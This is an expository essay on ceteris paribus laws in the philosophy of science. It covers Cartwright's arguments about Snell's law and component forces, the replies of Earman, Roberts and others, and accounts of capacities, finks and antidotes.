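# Ceteris paribus laws and regularities that hold only in shielded conditions

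## What a hedged law is

A *ceteris paribus* law, or hedged law, is a law that holds only when other things are equal, or only when nothing interferes. Science has a great many of them. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. A rise in demand raises the price of a good, if supply stays the same. Birds fly. All of these have exceptions, and scientists go on using them to explain and predict regardless. (The Latin means "other things being equal". Cicero used a form of it in advice on whom to help first, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ceteris Paribus Laws* quote, and writers on economic questions have used it since at least 1295.)

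Almost everyone accepts that biology and economics depend on generalizations with exceptions, but philosophers disagree about whether physics does too. Nancy Cartwright argued in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, an essay in her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, that physics has no exceptionless quantitative laws either. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, answered that the laws of fundamental physics need no hedge, and that many philosophers who think otherwise have confused two different problems.

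### A match and a ray of light

A match usually lights when struck, but it may not if it is damp or a gust catches it. Keil, in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, calls such a case an exception, meaning that the condition in the law holds but the outcome does not occur. A match that stays in its box is not an exception, because it has not been struck. Dampness and gusts are disturbing factors, things the law does not mention that can make the outcome differ from the one it gives.

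The obvious way to repair a hedged law is to add the missing conditions, such as a dry match, still air and enough oxygen. Bertrand Russell explained the problem with this in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* (1912). A law about events is useful only if the events recur, so it has to describe them loosely, without specifying details like the exact force of the strike. But some time always passes between a cause and its effect, and something can go wrong in between. In Russell's example, someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, and an earthquake happens before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, the cause has to include the machine's surroundings, and the more of them it includes, the less likely it is to recur. A law that included the whole environment would have no exceptions, but it would probably apply to only one case.

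Russell concluded that a mature science does not aim at laws of this sort. On his account, physicists studying how fast bodies fall find that the answer depends on the bodies' shape and the density of the air, then on latitude and altitude, and in theory on the position of the sun and moon. Physics may well advance this way, but its textbooks still contain laws with the same problem as the match. Cartwright's favourite example is Snell's law.

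Snell's law describes how light bends when it passes from one transparent material into another. If the ray meets the surface at an angle θ to the perpendicular and continues on the other side at an angle θₜ, then

sin θ / sin θₜ = n₂ / n₁

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials. (The index of a material is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in that material.) Suppose light passes from air, with an index of about 1, into glass with an index of 1.5, and meets the surface at 30 degrees. The sine of the new angle is 0.5 divided by 1.5, so the ray continues at about 19.5 degrees. Miles Klein's textbook *Optics*, from which Cartwright takes the example, gives the law on page 21 for any two dielectric media, which are electrical insulators such as glass or water. It adds no qualification.

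A calcite crystal is also a dielectric, so it meets the stated condition. But calcite produces two refracted rays where glass produces one, and measurements show that only one of the two obeys Snell's law. Calcite is optically anisotropic, meaning that its refractive index depends on the light's direction and polarization (the orientation of the wave's vibration). Snell's law holds for isotropic media, whose optical properties are the same in every direction. Klein adds this restriction only some 500 pages after first stating the law, when deriving it from electromagnetic theory.

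Cartwright points out that most media are anisotropic, so the unqualified version of Snell's law isn't even true for the most part. The refined version, which is restricted to isotropic media, is true but doesn't apply to calcite or similar materials. Physicists still use the unqualified law to explain what happens in nearly isotropic media, because the two rays there run close together and close to the angle it gives. Cartwright calls this a decision that the known laws of nature don't require. She rightly limits the point to what we knew before the full electromagnetic theory, because that theory also covers anisotropic media. With it, physicists can specify where Snell's law stops applying and explain what happens beyond that point, so the law is a good example of a law with exceptions but a rather weak example of a gap in what physics covers.

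### What philosophers asked of a law

Philosophers of science used to have a stricter idea of what counts as a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a law of nature, in the traditional sense, as a true, universal, logically contingent statement that supports counterfactual claims. Newton's second law, which equates force with mass times acceleration, was a standard example.

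"Universal" means that the law holds for every object at every place and time; on the classical view, Keil adds, it may not even mention a particular object, place or time. "Logically contingent" means that logic and the meanings of words do not settle whether the law is true, which excludes "all bachelors are unmarried". An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* illustrates the demand about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened. Presumably, no sphere of gold at any place or time measures a mile or more across, and no sphere of uranium does either. The gold claim is an accident, true only because nobody has ever piled up that much gold; with unlimited material, someone could have built the sphere. The uranium claim is a plausible law because uranium's critical mass guarantees that no such sphere will exist, however much material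 is available.

According to Reutlinger and Unterhuber's *Thinking about Non-Universal Laws* (2014), the same traditional view also requires that new evidence can confirm a law and that a law explains and predicts.

Hedged laws are awkward because they meet some of these demands and fail others. Snell's law in its unqualified form is not universal, and so, strictly, not true. Yet it correctly gives the path that a ray in glass would have taken at 40 degrees instead of 30, and it explains the path that the ray did take. One response is to deny that such generalizations are laws and conclude that the sciences that rely on them explain nothing, which is hard to believe of biology. Other philosophers deny that they are laws but hold that explanation does not require universal laws. Still others call them laws because they serve most of the purposes of laws, and must then explain what the hedge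 means. Whether to call them laws is partly a matter of terminology, but what the hedge means is a substantive question.

### What the hedge can mean

"Other things being equal" covers two quite different conditions. Gerhard Schurz separated them in *Ceteris paribus laws* (2002).

A comparative hedge requires that disturbing factors stay the same. For example, heating a gas increases its volume proportionally, other things being equal. This chiefly means that the pressure, whether high or low, must not change between measurements. The law compares two states of the gas that differ in temperature but agree in the other factors that temperature does not itself influence. Similarly, more alcohol in a driver's blood raises the probability of an accident, other things being equal. This hedge holds the road and the weather fixed but should not hold the driver's reaction time fixed, since slow reactions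 are part of how alcohol causes accidents.

An exclusive hedge requires that disturbing factors be absent. For example, the law that planets move in ellipses holds only when the sun's gravity is the only significant force on the planet. A steady extra pull would spoil the ellipse as surely as a changing one, so it isn't enough for other things to be "equal". Cartwright suggests "other things being right" as a better reading of the Latin, and it does suit exclusive hedges better.

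Plenty of laws carry both. The gas has to keep its pressure, and it also has to be close to an ideal gas, one whose molecules hardly affect each other. A rise in demand raises the price only if supply stays constant (the comparative part) and no government fixes the price (the exclusive part). Comparative laws with no exclusive hedge at all are rare, but classical mechanics has one. The total force on a body is the sum of its component forces, each of them the share due to one source, so for forces along a single line

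a = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / m

If f₁ grows by Δ and the other forces stay fixed, the acceleration grows by Δ/m, whatever the values of the other forces, because the forces add up. When causes interact, as they do in most systems of any complexity, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, and the law holds only within certain limits.

The two hedges also differ in how hard they are to test. An experimenter can test a comparative law without knowing what the other factors are. She splits a sample at random, changes the quantity of interest in one half, and compares the halves. Random assignment spreads the unknown factors roughly evenly between the halves but does not remove them, so it helps much less in testing a law that holds only when those factors are absent.

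An exclusive hedge is definite if a finite list of conditions can replace it, and indefinite otherwise. Replacing a definite hedge turns the hedged claim "As are Bs" into the strict claim "whatever is both A and C is B", where C is the list. For Snell's law, C is that both media are isotropic. For planetary ellipses, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, give the condition that no force acts on the orbiting body or the dominant body except the gravity of the other. They regard such hedges as laziness because the speaker could have stated the condition.

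An indefinite hedge covers more exceptions than any finite list could include. Birds fly, but not penguins, and not birds with a broken wing, with oil on their feathers, or in a box too small to open their wings in. However many of these exceptions someone adds to the law, there will still be another. Laws with indefinite hedges are the ones said to be false without the hedge and trivial with it.

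It is harder to tell which laws have indefinite hedges than one might think from the bird example. The law of thermal expansion gives the change in length of a metal bar as ΔL = kL₀ΔT, where L₀ is the original length, ΔT the change in temperature and k a constant for the metal. The philosopher Marc Lange argued that nobody could complete this law, because one would have to exclude a person hammering on the end of the bar, a rigid casing around its sides, and so on without end. Earman and colleagues reply that the list is endless only for someone who avoids the vocabulary of physics, which can replace it with the single condition that no external stresses act on the boundary of the bar. They seem to be right about this example. A hedge can look indefinite merely because the speaker lacks the right concept, or because nobody has yet found the condition. But their reply relies on a science that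 has a general term for everything that could interfere, and no one has produced such a term for whatever keeps a bird on the ground.

### Exceptions, applications and the reach of law

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether laws have exceptions, whether anyone can apply a theory without extra assumptions, and whether laws govern every part of the world. Answering one does not settle the others.

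An astronomer who computes the orbits of the planets from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation has to assume that no other large masses are nearby and that no significant forces besides gravity act on the planets. Newton's laws do not supply that assumption. If it is false, her prediction will fail, but the failure is not an exception to the laws, which relate acceleration to the total force, whatever its sources. A theory can therefore be strictly true and still predict nothing until someone adds a description of the case. Carl Hempel called an assumption of this kind a "proviso", and Earman and Roberts complain that other philosophers have wrongly cited him in support of the claim that the laws of fundamental physics have exceptions.

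How much the laws cover is a separate question from whether they have exceptions. Cartwright takes seriously the possibility that no law dictates what happens on most occasions: "God may have written just a few laws and grown tired." Such a world need not contain any exceptions. Suppose that the refined Snell's law were true and that no law covered anisotropic media. Light in glass would behave with perfect regularity. Light in calcite, which is anisotropic, would be governed by no law and so could not violate one. Cartwright believes the world is something like this, but she claims only that this picture is as plausible as one in which laws cover everything.

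Her opponents Earman and Roberts are more careful here than their titles suggest. They allow that the world may, for all anyone knows, be too messy for exact laws. But they maintain that if typical theories in fundamental physics were true, there would be strict laws, and that physicists aim at strict laws and look for new candidates when the old ones fail. In a later paper with Smith, they count seven theses in the literature, from the modest one that economics or psychology may legitimately posit hedged laws to the claim that all of the world's laws are hedged. They reject all seven, using several arguments because some of the theses concern scientific method, some the content of current theories, and some the world itself.

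Engineers rely on hedged generalizations constantly. A car's maximum speed on a dry, flat road is a certain function of the distance between the gas pedal and the floor. The encyclopedia article *Laws, Scientific* points out that this is not a law of nature, yet it correctly gives what the speed would have been with the pedal half an inch from the floor. It no longer does so after certain changes to the engine. Predictions, designs and safety guarantees all combine general laws with a description of the conditions. When a hedge is definite, someone can check whether it is met. A steel rail clamped rigidly at both ends will not lengthen on a hot day by the amount the expansion law gives. It will push against the clamps and may buckle, and an engineer who knows the law's condition about stresses can predict that. If the hedge is indefinite, no finite inspection can establish that nothing will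 interfere. A safety guarantee that depends on such a law, whether for a bridge or an AI system, is uncertain for the same reason. Strict laws would not entirely remove this uncertainty. Even if Earman and Roberts are right about fundamental physics, the guarantee still depends on someone having described the situation without leaving out anything that matters.

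## Whether the laws of physics describe what bodies do

*Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, another essay from Cartwright's 1983 book, argues that the basic laws of physics don't describe how things behave. Most people who think about laws of nature assume that they do, an assumption she calls the facticity view. Snell's law was easy to criticize because a more careful textbook could have stated it correctly. Her examples here are the law of gravitation and Coulomb's law, which few people regard as careless shorthand for a more accurate law.

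She also reverses the usual ranking of the sciences. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had argued that biology has no laws of its own because its generalizations have exceptions, as an engineer's rules of thumb about radios do. Cartwright cites a textbook on chordates, which says that American knife fish often swim slowly with their bodies straight, live in Central and South America, and hide by day under river banks or among roots. This describes what knife fish do at least most of the time, whereas the law of gravitation, she claims, is not true of bodies even most of the time.

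### Two charged spheres

Newton's law of gravitation gives the attraction between two bodies with masses m and m′ a distance r apart. Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges q and q′, which is a repulsion if the charges have the same sign:

F = Gmm′/r² (gravitation)

F = kqq′/r² (Coulomb)

where G and k are constants. Take two spheres of 1 kilogram each, with their centres 1 metre apart. By the law of gravitation they attract each other with about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons, roughly the weight of seven billionths of a gram. Now put a charge of about 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs on each sphere, with the same sign on both. (This takes some 540 million surplus electrons per sphere, which isn't many.) By Coulomb's law the spheres repel each other with the same 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. If nothing else acts on them and they start at rest, they stay where they are.

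Suppose that each law gives the total force between the two spheres. Then the law of gravitation implies an attraction, Coulomb's law implies a repulsion, and both are wrong, because the force is zero. Both are also wrong when the forces don't balance. If the charge on each sphere doubles, the repulsion by Coulomb's law rises to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons, but the total force is a repulsion of about 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons, which neither law gives. The error can be much larger. In a hydrogen atom, the electric force between the electron and the proton is about 10³⁹ times the gravitational force, so the law of gravitation gives far too small a value for the total force.

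The natural repair is to add an exclusive hedge to the law of gravitation: if no forces other than gravitational ones are at work, two bodies attract each other with a force of Gmm′/r². Cartwright accepts that this is true, or at least that physicists hold it true. But the spheres carry charges, so the hedged law doesn't apply to them. Coulomb's law with a matching hedge doesn't apply either, because the spheres have mass. This leaves two true laws that don't explain why the spheres stay put, although any physics student could explain it by citing those laws.

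So truth and explanatory power trade off, on Cartwright's account. She calls the student's method explanation by composition of causes, using John Stuart Mill's phrase. It works only if each law keeps the same form in combination as it has alone, so the gravitational term has to be Gmm′/r² whether or not the spheres carry charges. But charged spheres move as both causes together make them move, so a law true of them would have to give the joint effect, while a law used to explain their motion by this method has to give the effect its own cause would have had without the other.

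Someone might try to escape by writing a single law for bodies that have both mass and charge:

F = (Gmm′ − kqq′)/r²

where a positive F is an attraction. This is true of the spheres, and it gives zero. Cartwright calls such laws super laws and has several complaints about them. Often nobody has one. Where somebody does, it may explain very little: "all carbon atoms have five energy levels" doesn't explain why this sample of carbon has five, just as "they all do" doesn't explain why the quail in the garden bobs its head. And even a good super law leaves out how the result comes about. She seems to be right about that. The spheres stay put because an attraction offsets a repulsion, and someone who knew only that F is zero for these values wouldn't know it. But this natural way of putting the point treats the attraction and the repulsion as two things that are both there, which causes trouble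 for her later.

In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, she had concluded that explanation must rely on something other than laws. Here she calls that view absurd, since it would require one way of explaining for isolated causes and a secret second way for mixed ones. Scientists do explain with laws, she now holds, and the laws they explain with do not state facts. She has no quarrel with electrons or other unobservable things. (In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine from about the time of her 1999 book *The Dappled World*, she said she didn't think she had ever described the argument as an attack on realism, only as an attack on the truth of certain very abstract principles. In the essay itself she does accept the label "anti-realist", though she adds that it may mislead.)

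### Whether the attraction and the repulsion both exist

A physicist will probably object that the law of gravitation gives only the force due to gravity, which is one component of the total force, and that Coulomb's law gives another. Both component forces exist, each has exactly the size that its law gives, and they add as vectors to zero. On this reading, both laws are true without qualification.

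Cartwright thinks this story is nice but only a metaphor. People add the numbers that represent forces when they calculate, but "Nature does not 'add' forces." Only the resultant force occurs, and it is neither the gravitational force nor the electric one. She considers whether the laws might instead describe the powers of bodies, but she does not yet know of a very promising account of powers.

Mill thought that each force's separate effect was a real part of the result. He held that in mechanics no cause prevents another from having its full effect. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body moves in a given time exactly as far in each direction as the force in that direction would have carried it alone. Cartwright replies that a body heading steadily north-east has travelled neither due north nor due east, so no purely northward motion can be part of what it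 did. A body pulled left and right by two equal forces does not move, yet Mill would have to say it moved both ways.

Mill's rule can also give the wrong distances when the forces depend on where the bodies are, which is close to a point that the philosopher Sheldon Smith made in 2010. If the spheres start from rest, gravity alone would bring them about 65 centimetres closer together in 24 hours. Electric repulsion alone would move them only about 44 centimetres farther apart, because it weakens as the gap widens, while gravity strengthens as the gap narrows. Adding the two motions gives an approach of about 21 centimetres, but the spheres do not in fact move. In *Forces in a true and physical sense*, Dethier reconstructs Smith's argument for gravitating bodies and sensibly concludes that the strength of each force depends on where the bodies really are, with all the forces acting, but that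 at any instant the relation between each force and the acceleration it contributes doesn't depend on the other forces. These contributions add up, so a version of Mill's rule still holds for accelerations.

Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, also points out a gap in Cartwright's reply to Mill. Cartwright shows that a northward motion is not part of a north-eastward one, but it doesn't follow that a northward *force* is not part of a north-eastward force. Wilson still thinks the conclusion is correct, because a component can be larger than the total and can point in another direction, and parts don't do that. If components were parts, the zero total force on each sphere would have two parts of 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons each.

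In 1981 Lewis Creary defended component forces by distinguishing laws of causal influence from laws of causal action. A law of influence, such as gravitation or Coulomb's law, gives the forces or other influences that operate in a situation. A law of action gives what results from those influences, alone or together. In mechanics it is Newton's second law combined with vector addition. For the spheres, the laws of influence give an attraction and a repulsion, both real, and the law of action gives an acceleration of zero. Creary regards the resultant force as a mathematical fiction, so there are only two forces on each sphere, and he does not have to explain how one force could be part of another.

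Cartwright replied to Creary in the 1983 version of her essay. She conceded that he "may well be right about resultant and component forces", which matters because gravity and electricity were her opening example. But she denied that his approach works in the rest of science.

### Diffusion and the energy levels of carbon

If a still liquid contains more salt at one end than at the other, the salt drifts towards the weaker end. Fick's law, which dates from 1855, gives the rate:

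J = −D dc/dx

Here J is the flow of salt, c its concentration, x the position along the liquid, and D a coefficient for the mixture. Fourier's law for heat and Ohm's law for electric current are equally simple. Each gives the flow correctly as long as only one kind of cause is operating. But if the temperature also varies along the liquid, the temperature difference drives a flow of salt as well, which physicists call the Soret effect. Nobody could find this by putting Fick's law and Fourier's law side by side, because one relates the flow of salt to differences in salt and the other relates the flow of heat to differences in temperature. The combined law needs a new term:

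J = −D dc/dx − D′ dT/dx

where T is the temperature and neither of the old laws supplies the coefficient D′.

The new term adds to the old one, so there is a law of action here. Cartwright objects that it covers little beyond this case. Lars Onsager proposed a general method for such cross-effects in 1931, but she cites the physicist C. A. Truesdell, who thought its principles vacuous because every new problem needed a fresh choice of which forces to pair with which flows. Truesdell was a hostile critic, and Onsager won the 1968 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the relations at the centre of the method, so this part of her case is weaker than she makes it look. Still, Onsager's method doesn't do for flows what vector addition does for forces. It gives the form of the combined equations near equilibrium and some relations among their coefficients, but the coefficients themselves have to come from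 elsewhere. She also reports a colleague's estimate that the available methods of statistical mechanics cannot handle 90 per cent of engineering systems, which engineers analyse "by whatever means seem appropriate". The figure is one engineer's guess from more than forty years ago, but the practice he describes is familiar.

Her other case is the carbon atom, whose ground state has five energy levels. Textbooks derive them in stages. If each outer electron moves in the average field of the others, there is one level. Correcting for the difference between this average and the exact electric repulsion gives three levels. The interaction between an electron's spin and its orbital motion then splits the lowest of these into three, for a total of five.

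If the electric potential in carbon were the only one at work, there would be three energy levels. This counterfactual is true, but two attempts to state the electric forces' contribution as a law fail. "Whenever the electric potential is like that in carbon, three levels occur" is false of carbon itself, which has five. "The electric potential in carbon produces three levels" also fails, because the lowest of those three is not identical with any of the five. Cartwright agrees that the counterfactual matters to the explanation, but she asks how a truth about levels that would exist in quite different circumstances can be relevant to the levels that actually exist.

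The carbon case refutes the idea that the separate effects always survive as parts of the joint effect. It is a much weaker objection to Creary, because in quantum mechanics the potentials add even though the energy levels don't. Physicists add the spin term to the electric terms and solve Schrödinger's equation for the sum, and this general rule works for oxygen as well as carbon. The three-level law is also close to the truth, since carbon's three lowest levels lie within about 0.005 electronvolts of one another and the next is more than 1.2 electronvolts above them. Cartwright worries that influences like Creary's are often just "shadow occurrences" that stand in for effects nobody can find, and she wants experimental grounds for each one. Her demand is reasonable, but physicists did not introduce electric repulsion or the magnetism of electrons to defend a philosophical theory of laws.

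### The law and the equation of motion

Earman and colleagues think that Cartwright has blamed the wrong thing. The law of gravitation has no time variable in it. It relates a force to masses and a distance, and on its own it implies nothing about how anything moves. To predict a motion, a physicist needs an equation of motion, which is a differential equation with time as the independent variable, and she has to derive it from the laws together with a description of the case. For two spheres that each have mass m and charge q, she gets

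d²r/dt² = −(2/m)(Gm² − kq²)/r²

(The 2 is there because both spheres move.) Suppose a student overlooks the charges and sets q to zero. Her equation predicts that the spheres will meet after about 27 hours, but they won't. Her mistake, like that of an astronomer who overlooks a nearby mass, is in her description of the case, not in the laws. The correct derivation uses the law of gravitation in exactly the same form.

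Many familiar "laws" are equations of motion or consequences of them. Kepler's ellipses depend on the absence of outside forces and on the planet's starting position and speed. The law of free fall assumes that there is no air resistance, an assumption that is not itself a law of nature. Earman and colleagues place the idealizations of physics in these derived results, not in the laws that physicists derive them from. This is a good explanation of why physics looks so full of hedged laws.

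This does not yet answer Cartwright, because she framed her argument in terms of forces. On her view, the law of gravitation is wrong about the force between the spheres before we consider their motion. Earman and colleagues reply that the law is about component forces. They argue that successful theories refer to component forces, that there seems to be no natural way to rephrase the theories without them, and that Cartwright has no good reason to believe in resultants but not in components. Components can also be measured, contrary to what Cartwright suggested. When someone stands still on a bathroom scale, the total force on her is about zero, but the scale shows her weight. A torsion balance similarly measures the electric force between charged bodies by setting it against the twist of a fibre.

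Strictly, the scale in this example registers the push between her feet and the platform, which matches her weight only while she isn't accelerating up or down. In free fall it would read zero, although gravity would pull on her as hard as ever. Massin, in *The Composition of Forces*, concludes that an instrument can measure a force directly only when something counteracts it. This doesn't support Cartwright's argument, because the push on her feet is itself a component force, so the scale still measures a component.

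### Two complete causes for every acceleration

Wilson has a better argument against component forces, one that doesn't depend on measurement. Suppose a resultant force exists alongside its components. By Newton's second law, the resultant is enough to produce the body's acceleration, but so are the components acting together. Unless the resultant and the components are the same thing, every such acceleration has two complete causes, as if everyone who died by shooting had been hit by two fatal bullets at once. That is hard to believe, so either the resultant or the components must not exist.

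Wilson holds that the resultant force is real because Newton's second law, as physicists usually write it, includes a single force. She also appeals to experience, since someone on a tilt-a-whirl feels one force pinning her to the wall, not separate gravitational and centrifugal forces.

Unlike Cartwright, Wilson doesn't give up facticity. One of her proposals is that the law of gravitation holds only where other influences are negligible, so it doesn't misdescribe the charged spheres. (On another, the law describes how a stable disposition shows itself.) The law still helps to explain what the spheres do, because a further law of composition determines what the influences do together from what each would do alone. In effect, she accepts the hedged law of gravitation but denies that the hedge makes it useless. This is a fair reply to the trade-off and answers the question about carbon, since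 a truth about other circumstances can explain what happens in these if a law connects the two. Massin objects that Wilson restricts the scope of a physical law for purely philosophical reasons, since Newton's law contains no clause about other forces. Wilson also has to define "mixed circumstances" without mentioning the several forces that, on her view, aren't there.

The resultant force cannot be an additional force alongside its components. Massin reports an argument for this from Andreas Hüttemann. Newton's second law requires physicists to sum all the forces on a body. If the resultant were an additional force, they would have to include it in the sum, and every body would accelerate at twice its actual rate.

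The total force also leaves out things that matter. When two equal teams pull on a rope in a tug of war, the total force on every segment of it is zero, just as it is for a rope lying slack on the grass, yet only the first rope is likely to snap. Massin argues more generally that opposed forces put a body under pressure or tension, which people can feel and instruments can measure. Wilson discusses a similar case, two arm wrestlers whose hands press together without moving, and suggests that potential energy and the positions of the body's parts might account for the difference. Maybe they could, but anyone who wants to know whether the rope will hold works out how hard each team is pulling, and it is odd to use those pulls in the calculation and then deny that they exist.

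Massin himself holds that components and resultants both exist, and that the resultant is simply the part of the components that nothing counteracts. He imagines Romeo near a cliff. Tybalt pushes him towards the edge with 20 newtons, and Juliet pulls him back with 10. Half of Tybalt's push cancels Juliet's pull and the other half is the resultant, so Tybalt is wholly responsible for the fall. In the case of the spheres, the two forces cancel completely, and there is no resultant. This account works well for forces along a line, but it needs much more metaphysics when two horses tow a barge from opposite banks of a canal. Massin has to split each horse's pull into a forward part and a sideways part. Then either the parts that a pull has depend on whether the other horse is pulling, or, in an alternative he considers, the barge literally breaks the forces into pieces.

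Dethier argues that the components are the real forces and that the total just represents their combined effect. Wilson's preference for the total assumes that a body has only one real acceleration. But a body's total acceleration depends on the frame of reference. In a frame centred on the Earth, the moon accelerates towards the Earth, while in a frame for the whole solar system it accelerates roughly towards the sun, which pulls it about twice as hard as the Earth does. To decide which frame is right, Newtonian physicists already need to know the forces.

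His positive argument comes from Newton's third law. Every force on a body is one half of a pair, and the other half acts on some other body. The sun and the moon pull each other, as do the Earth and the moon. The total force on the moon is not half of any such pair. Replacing the separate forces with their total therefore does not change predictions about the moon, but it leaves out what happens to everything else.

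Astronomers have relied on the principle that a force on one body must come from something that also acts on other bodies. Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers soon found Neptune. He tried the same with Mercury and proposed a planet called Vulcan, which nobody found. In 1882 Simon Newcomb argued that no planet or group of planets could have the required effect on Mercury without also disturbing the motions of Mercury's and Venus's orbits in ways that astronomers would have noticed. Mercury was a serious problem for Newton's theory because astronomers could not simply posit whatever force made the total come out right.

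The same consideration answers an argument that Forster (1988) attributes to Cartwright. A cup rests on a table. Perhaps gravity pulls it down with 20 newtons and the table pushes it up with 20 newtons, but other pairs of equal and opposite forces would explain equally well why it stays still, and so would no forces at all. The component forces therefore look redundant. This argument would be strong if the cup were the only thing in the world, but a cup that presses on a table with 20 newtons can make the table sag, which it couldn't do without pressing on it. In *On Component Forces in Physics*, Rowbottom also defends component forces, on historical and operational grounds.

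Lange (2009), in *Tale of Two Vectors*, describes a dispute over whether the explanation of why forces add as vectors belongs to statics, the study of forces in balance, or to dynamics, the study of forces and motion. He doubts that philosophy alone should settle it. Cartwright's critics can use the rule of vector addition without explaining it, and nobody in this debate disputes that the rule works.

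### Causes without a rule of combination

In mechanics, then, Cartwright's argument fails. There are good reasons to believe in component forces, the law of gravitation is about them, and it needs no hedge to be true of the charged spheres. (At least, it is as true as Newtonian mechanics is. In general relativity gravity is not a force at all, so the whole dispute concerns how to read an older theory that still works very well.)

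It fails because mechanics has a general rule for combining forces, and other sciences often lack such a rule. Once a physicist knows what each force would be, the rule gives the joint result for any combination, including those nobody has tried. Cartwright suspects that classical mechanics may be the only discipline where a general law of action is always available. The way potentials add in quantum mechanics suggests that this is too pessimistic, but she is right that such rules are rare outside physics.

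In the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes* from his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill notes that water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and that the sweet taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. He thought this was why mechanics was a deductive science and chemistry was not, because in mechanics one can compute the effects of combinations that have never occurred. Physicists would now add that quantum mechanics covers hydrogen, oxygen and water alike. But that helps a chemist only where she can do the calculation, and it wouldn't have helped anyone who knew only how the two gases behaved separately.

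Medicine is in much the same position. Suppose that each of two drugs, taken alone, lowers blood pressure by ten points. Neither finding covers a patient who takes both, and her blood pressure may drop by twenty points, or by twelve, or by forty. Her doctor can't treat the drop as the sum of two component effects, because there is no general rule that the effects of drugs add up. Here the conflict Cartwright describes between truth and explanatory power does arise. The hedged generalization about each drug is true but doesn't cover the patient, while the unhedged one covers her but may well be false. The only way to find out what the drugs do together is to test the combination, and ten drugs make 1,013 combinations of two or more.

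## Capacities and dispositions: laws as statements of what things can do

Many philosophers think scientific laws ascribe capacities to things. A capacity is a stable power to contribute to an effect, and a thing keeps it even when other factors mask the result. For example, a doctor can say that each of two drugs tends to lower blood pressure without knowing what they will do together. Mill thought that reading laws this way got rid of exceptions altogether. He wrote in 1836 that the real law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, which is true even of a rising balloon.

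Cartwright had no good account of powers in 1983, but she offered one in *Nature's Capacities and their Measurement* (1989) and has defended it since. In *Reply*, her answer to three commentators on *The Dappled World*, she mentions using a magnet with her daughter to get an earring out from between the floorboards. Suppose the magnet pulls on the earring with 0.05 newtons, the earring weighs 0.02 newtons, and the boards grip it with up to 0.04 newtons. The earring stays put, but the magnet still has its capacity to lift it. If someone eases the boards apart until their grip falls to 0.02 newtons, the earring comes up.

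A hedged law such as "the magnet lifts the earring if nothing interferes" would also be true here, but it doesn't cover the case that needs explaining, just as the hedged law of gravitation doesn't cover the charged spheres.

### From the isolated case to the mixed one

Capacities are supposed to justify an inference that scientists make constantly. An experimenter isolates one factor from everything else that could affect the outcome and measures its effect. She assumes that the factor keeps the same capacity elsewhere. In a new situation, she lists the factors at work, takes the contribution each made in isolation, and combines these contributions by some rule.

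Cartwright, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that applying results from ideal conditions to other conditions makes no sense without capacities. Such results bear on other conditions only if the factor being studied has the same capacity in every setting. This is a good argument that scientists *assume* such stability, but the assumption can be false.

One of her own examples in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* shows how. A dose of acid can kill, and so can a dose of alkali, but someone who swallows both may survive because they neutralize each other. (Doctors don't treat people this way, partly because the reaction gives off heat.) As a crude model, measure the doses a and b in units such that one unit of acid neutralizes one unit of alkali, and suppose that the harm H depends on whatever is left over:

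H = |a − b|

Five units of acid or alkali alone do five units of harm. Adding these harms predicts ten units for someone who takes both, but the model gives zero. The direction of the effect also varies, because five units of acid harm a person who has taken nothing else but help one who has just swallowed five units of alkali.

A theorem of Schurz's, which the encyclopedia also reports, states the condition that fails here. Suppose that an outcome Y is a function of several independent variables. A comparative law connects one of them with Y, whatever the values of the others, if and only if the variables are non-interacting causes of Y, in a sense that Schurz defines technically. For a quantitative law, on which a given change in X₁ always makes the same difference to Y, the condition is easy to write down. Y has to be a sum

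Y = f(X₁) + g(X₂, …, Xₙ)

in which X₁ doesn't appear in the second term. The acceleration of a body as a function of the forces on it has this form, and |a − b| does not.

Whether causes interact therefore depends partly on which effect one picks. The leftover acid, a − b, is a sum, so the acid and the alkali contribute to it independently even though they interact in their effect on the patient. Mechanics seems to owe much of its success to the discovery of a quantity, force, to which causes contribute separately.

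A capacity can also be masked without being lost. The magnet still pulls on the stuck earring, so its capacity is only masked. But once the acid has reacted, the acid and its capacity to kill are gone, leaving only salt and water.

### Finks and antidotes

Capacities belong to a broader class of properties called dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. The obvious definition of a disposition is a conditional: a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) describes two kinds of case in which a thing has a disposition but the conditional is false.

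In a "fink", the stimulus itself removes the disposition before the response can occur. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire, one disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it. A device called an electro-fink detects any contact and immediately disconnects the wire from the generator. The wire is live, but no current would flow if something touched it. (Safety switches in household fuse boxes do something similar, though only after a little current has leaked.)

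An "antidote" leaves the disposition intact but interferes with the conditions it needs to have its effect. Arsenic is poisonous, but a person who takes the drug dimercaprol can survive it. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, discusses a pile of uranium above its critical mass, with boron rods that drop in when radioactivity rises. The uranium is still disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but the rods absorb the radiation and prevent one. David Lewis proposed to repair the definition by requiring that the thing keep the physical basis of its disposition for long enough. This solves the problem of the electro-fink but not that of the boron, which doesn't alter the uranium.

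Bird (2005) uses these cases to explain why some laws have hedges. Suppose a property, by its nature, disposes anything that has it to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. If the disposition guaranteed the response, everything with the property would respond that way whenever it received the stimulus, which would be a strict law. Because finks and antidotes can prevent the response even when the stimulus occurs, only a hedged law follows.

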